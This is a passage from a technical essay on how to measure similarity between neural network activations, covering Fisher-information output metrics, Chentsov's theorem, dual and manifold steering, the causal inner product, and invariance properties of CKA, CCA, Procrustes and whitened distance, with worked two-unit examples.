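Unlike WᵀW, the Fisher information varies from point to point. Suppose the two-unit network answers yes or no, and the probability p of "yes" is the sigmoid of its old output, the score. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives the Fisher information for a model of this kind as p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the score. Here g = (1, 1), so G is the matrix of ones multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.045 at a and 0.0066 at c. The same small step is therefore 2.6 times as long at a as at c. Adding up small steps gives a distance of 0.28 for raising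 the score from 3 to 5 and 0.87 for raising it from 0 to 2. The distance from a to b is still 0.

### Chentsov's theorem

A theorem by the statistician Nikolai Chentsov is the best reply to the objection that the analyst is still choosing KL over some other way of comparing probabilities. A metric on the space of probability distributions assigns an inner product to small changes at each point. According to the theorem, the Fisher information is the only such metric, up to one overall factor, that stays the same whenever we redescribe the outcomes without adding or losing information.

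Suppose we replace the token "wolf" with two tokens and let a fair coin decide which one the model prints. The coin flip doesn't depend on the text, so the split shouldn't change the distances between texts. The squared Fisher length of a small change in the probabilities is the sum of (δp)²/p over the tokens. After the split, the term for "wolf" becomes two terms of (δp/2)²/(p/2), which add up to (δp)²/p as before. In the squared Euclidean length, the term for "wolf" would go from (δp)² to 2(δp/2)², which is half as much.

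Anyone who accepts that only the information in the outputs matters can therefore choose only the metric's overall scale. But this principle also rules out using similarities among the outputs themselves. If a model assigns probability 1 to "dog" as the next word in one text, "wolf" in a second and "carburettor" in a third, the Fisher metric puts all three texts equally far apart. A text about dogs and one about wolves can be close only if the model gives some of the same next words a substantial probability after both.

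In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) used the theorem to argue that a model's outputs have a privileged geometry even though its activations don't. Picozzi ran ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on the same texts and calculated the Fisher distance between each model's next-token probabilities for every pair of texts. Two models' rankings of the pairs by this distance had an average correlation of 0.88. Rankings by the distance between activations had an average correlation of 0.62 in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last.

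Some of the models divide text into different tokens, so Picozzi also converted every prediction into probabilities for the next byte. Agreement between models with different tokenizers was then 0.91. But training pushes all of these models towards the same next-token probabilities, so we would expect their output distances to agree. The comparison shows that these distances are much the same from model to model, but it is weaker evidence that they are the right measure of similarity inside any one model.

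### Metrics at earlier layers

To apply the Fisher information at an earlier layer, we need to know how a small change there affects the final activation. The Jacobian J is the matrix of these effects: each entry is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes with one number in the earlier activation h. A small step δ at h moves the final activation by about Jδ, so

G(h) = JᵀC(λ)J

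If we multiply h by D, J becomes JD⁻¹ and the distances stay the same. Picozzi compared the predicted divergence, ½δᵀG(h)δ, with the actual KL divergence for 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt. The ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula follows from calculus, so the result confirms that the steps were small enough and the calculation was correct.

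Several papers carry a metric in the opposite direction, and the two approaches are easy to confuse because both use the name "pullback metric". *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) starts with Euclidean distance in the hidden layer and carries it back to the inputs. If K is the Jacobian from the input to the hidden layer, the resulting metric is KᵀK. Multiplying the hidden activations by D turns this into KᵀDᵀDK, which differs from KᵀK unless D preserves lengths. In the two-unit network with positive inputs, the rescaling changes the metric on the inputs from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that their measure doesn't change if we rotate the hidden activations or use different coordinates for the inputs, but neither result covers rescaling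 the hidden units by different amounts.

In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained small networks to turn two continuous inputs into yes-or-no values and combine them by a logical rule such as AND. They then calculated the metrics of a hidden layer and the output layer. The hidden layer's metric stretched the input space near the boundaries where either input's yes-or-no value changed, while the output metric stretched it only near the boundaries where the correct answer changed. The hidden layer's metric therefore reflects an intermediate step that the output metric omits. But it also depends on the weights in a way that the output metric does not, because copying a hidden unit would increase the stretching wherever that unit responds.

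### Dual steering

If output distances are a better guide than raw ones, an intervention that is small in output distance should disturb a model's behaviour less than one that is small in Euclidean distance. Researchers have tested this by steering, which means changing an activation while the model runs in order to change its output.

The usual method begins with a linear probe, a vector β for which βᵀλ indicates whether some concept is present, and adds a multiple of β to the activation. The result depends on how the network stores its activations, so the method can have different effects on two networks that compute the same function. In the original network, a probe that sums the two units is β = (1, 1). Adding it to a = (2, 1) gives (3, 2), and the output rises from 3 to 5. In the rescaled network, the probe with the same readings is (1, 0.1). Adding it to (2, 10) gives (3, 10.1), and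 the output rises from 3 to only 3 + 0.1 × 10.1 = 4.01.

The mistake, as Park, Nief and colleagues explain, is to treat a probe as a displacement. A probe measures activations, so it transforms the way unembeddings do. Their alternative, dual steering, adds β to the average unembedding μ and finds the activation that has this new average. In practice they take many small steps Δλ, each of which solves

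C(λ)Δλ = εβ

where ε is a small number. If we multiply the activations by D, this equation gives DΔλ, which is the same intervention in the new coordinates.

They prove that dual steering reaches any given probe reading with the smallest possible KL(old ‖ new). They also consider the case where the probabilities divide into a part that depends on the concept and a part that doesn't. For example, steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. If the probabilities divide this way for every activation with the target reading, dual steering also changes the part that doesn't depend on the concept as little as possible.

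The experiments compared dual steering with ordinary steering on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. The changes tested in Gemma included turning verbs into their third-person forms and English words into French. Both methods could bring the probability of the target concept close to 1, but dual steering kept more of the probability on the relevant pairs of words or images and changed the probabilities and ranking of the rest less. In one text, ordinary steering from "maintain" to "maintains" temporarily gave much of the probability to "to", while dual steering moved it directly from one verb form to the other.

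Ordinary steering did well in some cases, especially when β was the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Each method's score depends partly on KL divergence, which dual steering is designed to minimize, and the test covers only the final layer.

The method is also not fully independent of coordinates. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, C is close to zero in most directions and the equation for Δλ has no stable solution. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add 0.005 times the identity matrix to C. The identity is the Euclidean metric, so raw distance determines the step in exactly those directions where the outputs barely constrain it. Picozzi replaces the identity with a reference matrix R, which someone still has to choose at the start but which then changes along with the activations. The steps then agreed across different coordinates to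 within rounding error, whereas resetting R to the identity for each set of coordinates changed them substantially.

Picozzi steered 16 models in small steps towards the same targets by the Euclidean and output-based methods, and the Euclidean paths accumulated between 11 and 127 times as much KL divergence. The output-based method's advantage was greatest in early and middle layers and shrank towards the output. This comparison also measures the quantity that the output-based method minimizes, but the size of the difference shows how unevenly a raw distance of 1 can affect a model's predictions.

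Raw size was a better guide in another experiment, in which Picozzi switched off individual sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-410M and measured the effect on the output. The strength of a feature's activation had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the effect, compared with 0.997 for the Fisher prediction.

### Manifold steering

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which for weekdays is a closed loop. They fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities the model produces without steering. Then they steered the activations from one answer to another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and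 measured how far the resulting outputs were from the second curve. Neither steering method minimizes this distance directly.

On all four tasks, following the curve kept the outputs closer to normal. The first two columns of results show the accumulated deviation from normal outputs, and the last two show the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

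| Task | Deviation, curve | Deviation, straight line | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would move the outputs along their normal curve. The paths they found resembled the activation curve more than straight lines did. For weekdays, these paths had an R² of 0.77 with the activation curve, against 0.42 for straight lines, where 1 would be a perfect match.

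These results count against straight-line distance between remote activations, but not against Euclidean distance as such. Wurgaft and colleagues measure length along the activation curve by adding up small Euclidean distances, so the correlations in the table's fourth column support raw distance between *neighbouring* activations, at least at this site in this model. But the correlations may overstate the match, because if points lie in the same order on two open curves and are fairly evenly spaced on both, the distances along the curves will correlate almost perfectly however else the curves differ.

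A similar experiment with a network that predicts video frames gave correlations of 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line. But Wurgaft and colleagues used, as the outputs, probabilities they had calculated from the Euclidean distances between activations, so we can't use this result to judge whether the network's own outputs supply a metric.

### The causal inner product

Both steering methods let the metric vary across the space. In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch had proposed a single inner product for the whole space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, explain that it was meant to unify different ways of representing a concept as a direction. One such direction is the difference between the unembeddings of "queen" and "king". Another is the vector added to an activation to make the model predict "queen" instead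 of "king". Since activations and unembeddings transform differently, we need an inner product to match them.

A causal inner product puts two concepts at right angles whenever we can vary them independently, as we can with gender and language. Park, Choe and Veitch's example uses Σ, the covariance matrix of all the unembeddings, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. The inner product is γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′ for unembeddings and λᵀΣλ′ for final activations. Σ is the Fisher information at a point where the model gives every token equal probability, so the inner product is invariant under the same linear changes. But it does not meet Chentsov's condition, because splitting "wolf" into two tokens would count that word twice.

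Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to hierarchies. They found that in the language model Gemma-2B, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". If that reflected how the model organizes concepts, it would be evidence for this inner product.

Golechha, Bushnaq and Schoots (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with categories that should have behaved differently. Words for joy were nearly at right angles to the vector for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", showed the same pattern as animals. The animal categories also showed it with random unembeddings in place of the trained ones.

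They give two reasons. First, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to whitening the unembeddings, which pushes them towards right angles with one another. It can make them all exactly perpendicular only if there are no more tokens than dimensions. Second, random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Their cosine averages 0, with a typical size of 1/√d, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

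The result for hierarchies then follows by arithmetic. Suppose 100 words have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we represent a category by the average of its words' vectors. The average of all 100 has a squared length of 1/100. The dot product of this overall average with the average of any ten of the words is 10 × (1/10) × (1/100), which is also 1/100. The difference between the two averages is therefore perpendicular to the overall average, whether the ten words are mammals or a random selection.

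Park, Choe and colleagues included a comparison with shuffled vectors, but Lee and colleagues argue that this comparison adds little. If we subtract an unrelated vector r from the vector for "mammal", the result contains −r, so it can hardly be perpendicular to r.

This criticism removes the evidence that had seemed to favour the causal inner product over other invariant ones, but it doesn't affect the causal inner product's invariance. Park, Nief and colleagues, who include the three original proposers, now raise a different objection. The causal inner product was supposed to identify steps that preserve certain differences between scores, such as the difference between the scores of "king" and "King". Even when a step preserves that difference, the probabilities of the two words can change greatly, because they also depend on every other token's score.

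### Merged activations and distances between remote ones

The output metric is strictly a pseudo-metric because it can give distance 0 to different points, as it does to a and b. In a classifier with a single yes-or-no output, it merges all activations with the same probability of "yes", so a layer of a thousand units has the geometry of a line. According to *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), avoiding this in a language model requires every direction in which the activations can vary to affect the probabilities. A vocabulary much larger than the number of dimensions usually ensures this at the final layer, although many directions have almost no effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token.

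Someone who holds this view can accept the mergers and say that a difference with no effect on the output is not a difference for the network. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) interprets directions of zero length more cautiously, as *locally* indistinguishable in their effects on predictions, because a larger change may still have an effect. If a ReLU's input is −0.1, raising it by 0.05 changes nothing, but raising it by 0.3 switches the unit on.

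Since the Fisher information varies from point to point, it also doesn't by itself give a distance between two activations that are far apart. We can compare their outputs directly or add up small distances along a path. Suppose a model answers questions about weekdays by giving the right day a probability of 0.9 and each neighbouring day 0.05. The direct Fisher distance, which is the length of the shortest path through all possible probability distributions, is 2arccos(Σ√(P(y)Q(y))). It is 2.27 for answers one day apart, 3.04 for two days and 3.14, the maximum, for three. By this measure Monday is hardly any closer to Wednesday than to Thursday. Adding up the direct distances between successive days instead gives 2.27, 4.53 and 6.80. Only the second method gives the circle of days that Wurgaft and colleagues describe, and to use it we have to choose to stay near outputs that the model normally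 produces.

A straight line between two contexts can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a model with three possible tokens gives "Paris", "Berlin" and "the" probabilities of 0.79, 0.01 and 0.20 in one context and 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20 in another. Halfway between the two final activations, the probabilities are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53, so "the", which both contexts allow, becomes the most likely token. Halfway between the two average unembeddings, they are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Park, Nief and colleagues show that the first kind of line favours what the contexts share, while the second combines what either allows. Both lines remain straight under every invertible change of coordinates, so invariance doesn't determine which midpoint is the real one.

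### Which outputs count, and from which site

For a given site and set of outputs, the network and Chentsov's condition together determine the metric G at every activation, including how much each unit counts relative to the others. Someone still has to choose which outputs to use.

Most of this work compares only the model's next-token probabilities, and Wurgaft and colleagues list this as a limitation. Suppose a story set in Paris and another set in Berlin both reach a point where the next word is almost certainly "the". The next-token metric treats the two texts as nearly identical, although the model would continue them quite differently. If we compare whole continuations instead, the KL divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so it cannot decrease as the continuation gets longer. It can grow faster for some pairs of texts than for others, so the nearest neighbours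 can change. An analyst could also compare the words the model prints instead of its probabilities. If the model always prints the most likely word, any two activations with the same top word are at distance zero.

If all the information from the input passes through one layer, comparing final outputs gives the same distance between two inputs whichever such layer we start from, because the output is the same function of the input in every case. The distance then depends only on the two inputs and that function. The hidden activations matter only if we consider activations that no input produces, or if we change the activation at one place while holding the rest of the network's state fixed.

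In a transformer, for example, changing the residual stream at one token position in the last layer affects only the next token's probabilities. At an earlier layer, the change can also affect later tokens, because attention heads at later positions read from it. The result depends on what is in those other positions, so an analyst has to pick a context or average over several. The measure Yao and colleagues propose for keys does the latter by averaging over queries.

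If we counted the next layer's activations as the output, two activations that lead to different intermediate steps would be a nonzero distance apart, even if later layers cancel the difference. But to measure that distance, we would need a metric on the next layer's activations, which is the same kind of metric we were trying to derive.

The choice of divergence matters less for small steps, because the KL divergence in either direction gives the same Fisher information, and many other measures give it up to a constant factor. For large differences, the direction can change which activation is nearer. Suppose three activations give "yes" probabilities of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.55. The KL divergence from the first to the second is 0.30, and from the first to the third it is 0.26, so the third is nearer to the first. In the other direction the values are 0.15 and 0.30, so the second is nearer.

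Training does not settle which outputs to compare or which divergence to use. Language models first learn to predict the next token, and as Picozzi points out, the excess of their loss over its lowest possible value is a KL divergence. But that divergence is between the true next-token probabilities and the model's, and the loss does not compare the model's predictions for one text with its predictions for another. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding whole responses, which makes the response the natural output to count for that stage. A model trained in both stages therefore has at least two output metrics that could be considered its own, and they can differ in which texts they place close together.

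## The case for choosing the similarity structure to fit the claim

On the fifth view, nobody has to decide which of these output metrics is the model's own. Claiming that two texts lead to the same next word is different from claiming that they lead to the same story, and each claim needs its own measure. Claims about hidden activations differ in the same way. If the activations for the seven days of the week form a loop, stretching the space along one axis preserves the loop, but it can change whether Monday's activation is nearer to Tuesday's than to Sunday's.

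For every claim about activations, there is therefore a class of transformations that merely redescribe the activations, because they can't change whether the claim is true. On this view, researchers should specify this class and use a measure that is invariant under it. Klabunde and colleagues add that the measure should not be invariant under any other transformations, because it must still distinguish activations that the researcher regards as different. They give the example of word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". A rotation mixes these axes, so it isn't a mere redescription for a researcher who wants to interpret them.

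### What survives each class of transformations

The activations a = (2, 1), b = (1, 2) and c = (4, 1) from the original two-unit network show what is lost as the class gets wider.

Isometries are rotations, reflections and translations. They preserve every Euclidean distance, so b stays at 1.41 from a, and c stays at 2.

Similarities also allow us to multiply everything by one positive number. This can change the distances but not their ratios, so c remains 1.41 times as far from a as b is. The angle at a between the directions to b and c also stays at 135 degrees. Similarities don't preserve raw cosine, because translations can change it. Yao and colleagues list cosine among the quantities that similarities preserve, which is correct for the cosine between two *differences* of activations, or between activations after subtracting their average.

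An affine map applies an invertible matrix and then a translation. It can change lengths and angles, but points on a line stay on a line and midpoints stay midpoints. If the step from "man" to "king" equals the step from "woman" to "queen", the two steps stay equal. The map also preserves the number of dimensions that the activations span and everything that a linear readout with a bias can recover from them. But it can turn any triangle into any other, so for three points a, b and c that don't lie on a line, it doesn't preserve whether b or c is nearer to a.

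Continuous maps with a continuous inverse can also bend the space. A loop stays a loop and two separate pieces stay separate, but a straight line can become a curve. Suppose we cube the second unit's activation in the two-unit network and have the readout take the cube root:

f(x) = h₁ + ∛h₂

The function is the same for every input, and the activations are now (2, 1), (1, 8) and (4, 1), but no weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ now equals f for every input. Changing the weights alone could not have produced this network, because the layer now cubes a unit and the readout has an extra nonlinear step. So if we hold the architecture fixed, this class includes more transformations than weight changes can produce while preserving the function. The class suits the question of whether a layer keeps some piece of information in any form, but not the question of what the next layer can use, because an ordinary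 layer begins by taking weighted sums.

In two or more dimensions, continuous maps can move any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size, so a finite sample by itself has no interesting topology. Researchers get around this by using distances. For example, *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) links any two activations closer than a threshold and tracks how clusters merge as the threshold rises. Although the method is called topological, the thresholds at which clusters merge depend on raw distances.

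Finally, if we allow every invertible map, continuous or not, all that is preserved is which inputs receive the same activation. This can still matter because a later layer can't separate two inputs that an earlier layer has merged. But it is no longer a similarity structure in any useful sense, and Newman's objection in philosophy concerns how little we can learn from such minimal structure.

### Procrustes distance, CKA, CCA and whitened distance

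Researchers who compare two networks usually run the same n inputs through both and put the activations into tables X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. They then subtract each column's average, which removes the effect of translations. The common measures differ in which other transformations leave them unchanged.

Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection Q:

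min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

It is zero only if an isometry maps one set of activations to the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This equals the cosine between the dot-product tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each table flattened into a vector. It is 1 whenever a similarity transformation relates the two sets of activations.

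Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average squared correlation is

CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p

where Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), Q_Y is the same for Y, and p is the number of units in the narrower layer. Multiplying by (XᵀX)^(−1/2) whitens the activations, so CCA compares the two networks after removing all differences in variance between directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA makes nearly the same comparison but gives more weight to directions with more variance.

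Whitening also gives a distance between two activations u and v in one network, called the Mahalanobis distance:

d(u, v) = √((u − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − v))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix D, Σ becomes DΣDᵀ and the factors of D cancel, so the distance is invariant under all invertible affine maps.

The table compares the original activations of a, b and c with four alternatives.

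| Alternative activations for a, b and c | Procrustes distance | Linear CKA | CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated by 90 degrees: (−1, 2), (−2, 1), (−1, 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both units multiplied by 10: (20, 10), (10, 20), (40, 10) | 20.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 multiplied by 10: (2, 10), (1, 20), (4, 10) | 6.6 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Chosen to differ: (6, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) | 4.6 | 0.09 | 1 |

CKA gives the rescaled network in the third row 0.70, which is too low for anyone who thinks that two networks with the same outputs must represent inputs in the same way. CCA gives the last row a perfect match, even though b and c are close together and far from a in that row but are the most distant pair in the original network.

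### The price of wide invariance

CCA's perfect score in the last row is an instance of a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. The theorem covers any measure s(X, Z) that stays the same when we multiply X by an invertible matrix. If the n rows of X are linearly independent, and so are the n rows of Y, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

If X and Y each have n independent rows and at least n units, we can add rows to each until they form a basis of the whole space. Some invertible matrix A maps the first basis to the second, so Y = XA, and no measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps can distinguish X from Y. If we subtract the averages first, n − 1 units are enough, which is why the problem already appeared with two units and three inputs. For a layer with 4,096 units, CCA would need more than 4,097 inputs to distinguish anything, and many more for its scores to be informative.

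Whitened distance has the same problem inside a single network. Suppose we whiten n points in d dimensions, where n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that they span n − 1 dimensions, the most they can.

1. Let X be the table of activations after we subtract the average. XᵀX, which compares units, and XXᵀ, which compares points, always have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Here there are n − 1 of them.
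2. Whitening makes all the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX equal. We can choose the scale so that they equal 1, and those of XXᵀ then equal 1 as well.
3. The columns of X add up to zero, so the remaining eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is 0, belongs to the all-ones vector **1**. Only one matrix has these properties: XXᵀ = I − **11**ᵀ/n.
4. Each point therefore has a squared length of 1 − 1/n, and each pair of points has a dot product of −1/n. The squared distance between any two points is 2(1 − 1/n) + 2/n = 2.

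Every pair is equally distant, whatever the original distances were. For a, b and c, Σ⁻¹ has 1 and 7 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, and all three distances equal 2. (The squared distance is 4 instead of 2 because the usual covariance matrix divides by n − 1.)

With more inputs, the whitened distances are no longer all equal. Whitening still removes the effect of the units' scale, but the distances depend on which inputs the analyst included. If we add a fourth input with activation (4, 2), the whitened distance is 1.77 from a to b and 1.36 from a to c, so c is nearer to a. If the fourth input has activation (2, 5) instead, the distances are 0.85 and 1.67, so b is nearer.

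Whitening can also discard information that a network needs. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied networks with a fully connected first layer whose initial weights favour no direction. They prove that such a network's predictions depend on the data only through the training labels and the dot products between inputs. Whitening the training and test inputs together turns these dot products into the identity matrix if there are no more inputs than dimensions. The network can still fit the training labels, but its predictions for the test inputs are no better than chance. The damage shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and Wadia and colleagues expect it to be minimal when inputs greatly outnumber dimensions.

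But whitening can help with a different question. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that probes trained on whitened activations rely less on spurious correlations, such as the one between cows and grassy backgrounds in photographs. One of its theorems covers the case of more dimensions than training examples, where whitening makes all the examples equally distant from one another. Whitening plausibly helps because misleading features often vary a lot and so dominate raw distances, an advantage that whitening removes.

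Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a task with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one at the same depth. With linear CKA, they found it 99.3% of the time. With CCA, they found it 10.6% of the time when they averaged the squared correlations, which is about chance, and 1.4% when they averaged the unsquared correlations. In transformers, where all the layers they compared had the same width, every measure did better than chance, and CCA with squared correlations was among the best.

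"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) concludes that a similarity measure should be invariant under rotations and uniform scaling but not under every invertible matrix. One reason is that training itself isn't invariant under such matrices, since gradient descent learns faster along directions where the inputs vary more. Another is that separately trained networks tend to have similar directions of high variance, so the scales carry information. These are good reasons if the goal is to find which layers training made alike, but weaker ones if the goal is to find whether a linear readout can get the same information from two layers, because a readout can compensate for any nonzero scale.

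Measures with still wider invariance miss even more differences between representations. Mutual information, which measures how much one set of activations reveals about another, is unchanged by every invertible map. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, in a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish the first layer of such a network from the last.

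Researchers can also exchange one invariance for another. García-Castellanos and colleagues modified an existing method that replaces each activation with a list of its cosines to fixed reference activations. The method is meant to let the later layers of one network work with the earlier layers of another that was trained separately. Rotation and uniform scaling leave the lists unchanged, but the unequal rescaling that a ReLU permits does not. García-Castellanos and colleagues therefore subtracted each unit's average and divided by its standard deviation before taking the cosines. This makes the lists invariant under separate rescaling of each unit, but no longer under general rotations. The modified version worked better in a test that combined networks trained on different languages.

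In the two-unit network, standardizing the units over a, b and c makes c nearer to a in Euclidean distance and more similar to a by cosine, however we rescale unit 2. Standardizing gains invariance to rescaling individual units but gives up invariance to rotation. That exchange makes sense after a ReLU but would be a poor choice in a residual stream with RMSNorm, where later weights can undo rotation but not unequal rescaling. García-Castellanos and colleagues argue that little is lost, because in many dimensions, for any rotation of a random vector, some reordering of its coordinates has approximately the same effect. But that reordering depends on the vector, and they would need a single reordering that works for all the activations.

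### Equal probabilities and nearly equal ones

At the final layer of a language model, the outputs limit which classes a researcher can sensibly choose. If two models have equal probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their final activations because the readout is linear, given a condition that researchers call diversity. If we compare each token y with a fixed reference token y₀, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels:

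log(P(y)/P(y₀)) = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(y) − γ(y₀))

Suppose the final activations have m dimensions. Choose m tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ and λ′ be the matrix and the final activations of the second model. Equal probabilities mean that

Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x)

for every text x, so λ(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀλ′(x). The matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ doesn't depend on x, so one linear map relates the two models on every text. Diversity requires that such tokens exist and that the activations also span all m dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 easily meets the first requirement, since it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

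The earlier layers of the two models can differ in any way, including in architecture. Even if one model contains a cubing step, its final activations are still related by a linear map to those of any other model with the same probabilities and a linear readout. This makes linear maps the natural class for claims about final activations.

Constraints during training can narrow the class further. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that each input comes from hidden factors that lie on a sphere and cluster around one point for each class. They prove that a classifier trained to the lowest possible loss recovers these factors up to a linear map. If the classifier's weight vectors must also have length 1, it recovers them up to a rotation or reflection and one overall scale. The cosines between activations then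 equal the cosines between the true factors. Such a result could justify using raw cosine to measure similarity between the things represented, provided the data really has this form.

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee nearly equivalent activations. In their construction, one model's unembeddings all have the same length ρ and point in different directions, and its final activations for each label cluster around that label's unembedding. A second model has the same arrangement with the labels shuffled, so that different labels are neighbours. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same label for every input, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero, but the final activations stay where they were.

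They simulated this with ρ from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations never exceeded 0.001. Since CCA ignores all linear differences, a low score also rules out a match under every narrower class of transformations.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the final layer. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. The two classifiers had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they performed equally well without assigning nearly equal probabilities. In simpler simulated tasks, wider networks tended to have more similar representations, so representations may differ less between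 large models.

A different measure of closeness, the logit distance, does constrain the activations. It is the typical difference between the two models' scores, after we shift each model's scores to average zero. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (mμ)

where μ is the smallest variance of the scores along any of the m directions in which they vary. A small logit distance therefore guarantees a nearly linear relation between the activations, provided that μ isn't tiny.

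KL divergence also limits the logit distance if every token always has a probability of at least τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL

But the limit is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000. The paper shows that the dependence on τ can't be improved much.

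Engineers run into this when they train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. On a set of 100 image categories, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence classified 48.0% of images correctly and had a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with the teacher. Students trained to minimize the squared differences between their scores and the teacher's reached 49.3% and 0.76. In another test, teachers learned to recognize bird species and attributes such as crest colour. The KL students matched or exceeded their teachers on species, but linear probes on the students' activations identified the attributes only slightly better than chance.

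These results qualify the case for output metrics, most of which are based on KL divergence. A token with a probability of one in a million hardly affects the KL divergence, but its score affects the linear structure of the final activations as much as a likely token's score does. Two models can therefore produce almost identical similarities between texts, as measured by their likely continuations, even when no linear map relates the models' final activations.

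### A specification for claims about representations

Yao and colleagues turn the idea of matching measures to claims into a formal requirement. Their target is the Linear Representation Hypothesis, roughly the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, which they regard as a family of different claims. They propose that anyone who makes a claim about activations should state four things:

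- G, the group of transformations that count as redescriptions;
- M, the kind of mathematical object that the claim is about, such as a point, a direction or a subspace, and how it changes under G;
- F, the procedure that calculates this object from the activations;
- P, the property that the object is supposed to have.

On this view, G, the group of transformations that a researcher treats as redescriptions of the activations, must meet two conditions. First, if we transform the activations by a member of G, the procedure must return the correspondingly transformed object, and that object must still have the claimed property. Second, G must include the whole symmetry group of the site. A researcher may therefore count other transformations as redescriptions too, but may not leave out any of the site's symmetries.

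They then worked out the widest class under which common quantities keep their values. The table gives a selection.

| Quantity | Widest class | What prevents a wider one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of dimensions spanned, CCA | Affine maps | Depends on linear relations |
| Directions of greatest variance | Similarities | Depends on the order of the variances |
| Cosine between directions, linear CKA, nearest neighbours | Similarities | Depends on an inner product, up to scale |
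| Distance, size of an intervention, Procrustes distance | Isometries | Depends on a fixed scale |
| Penalty on the number or size of active features | Reordering and sign changes | Depends on the axes |

Whitened distance would belong in the first row. The audit covers only nested classes of this kind, so the standardized cosines of García-Castellanos and colleagues don't fit in it. Compared with raw cosines, each is unchanged by some transformations that change the other.

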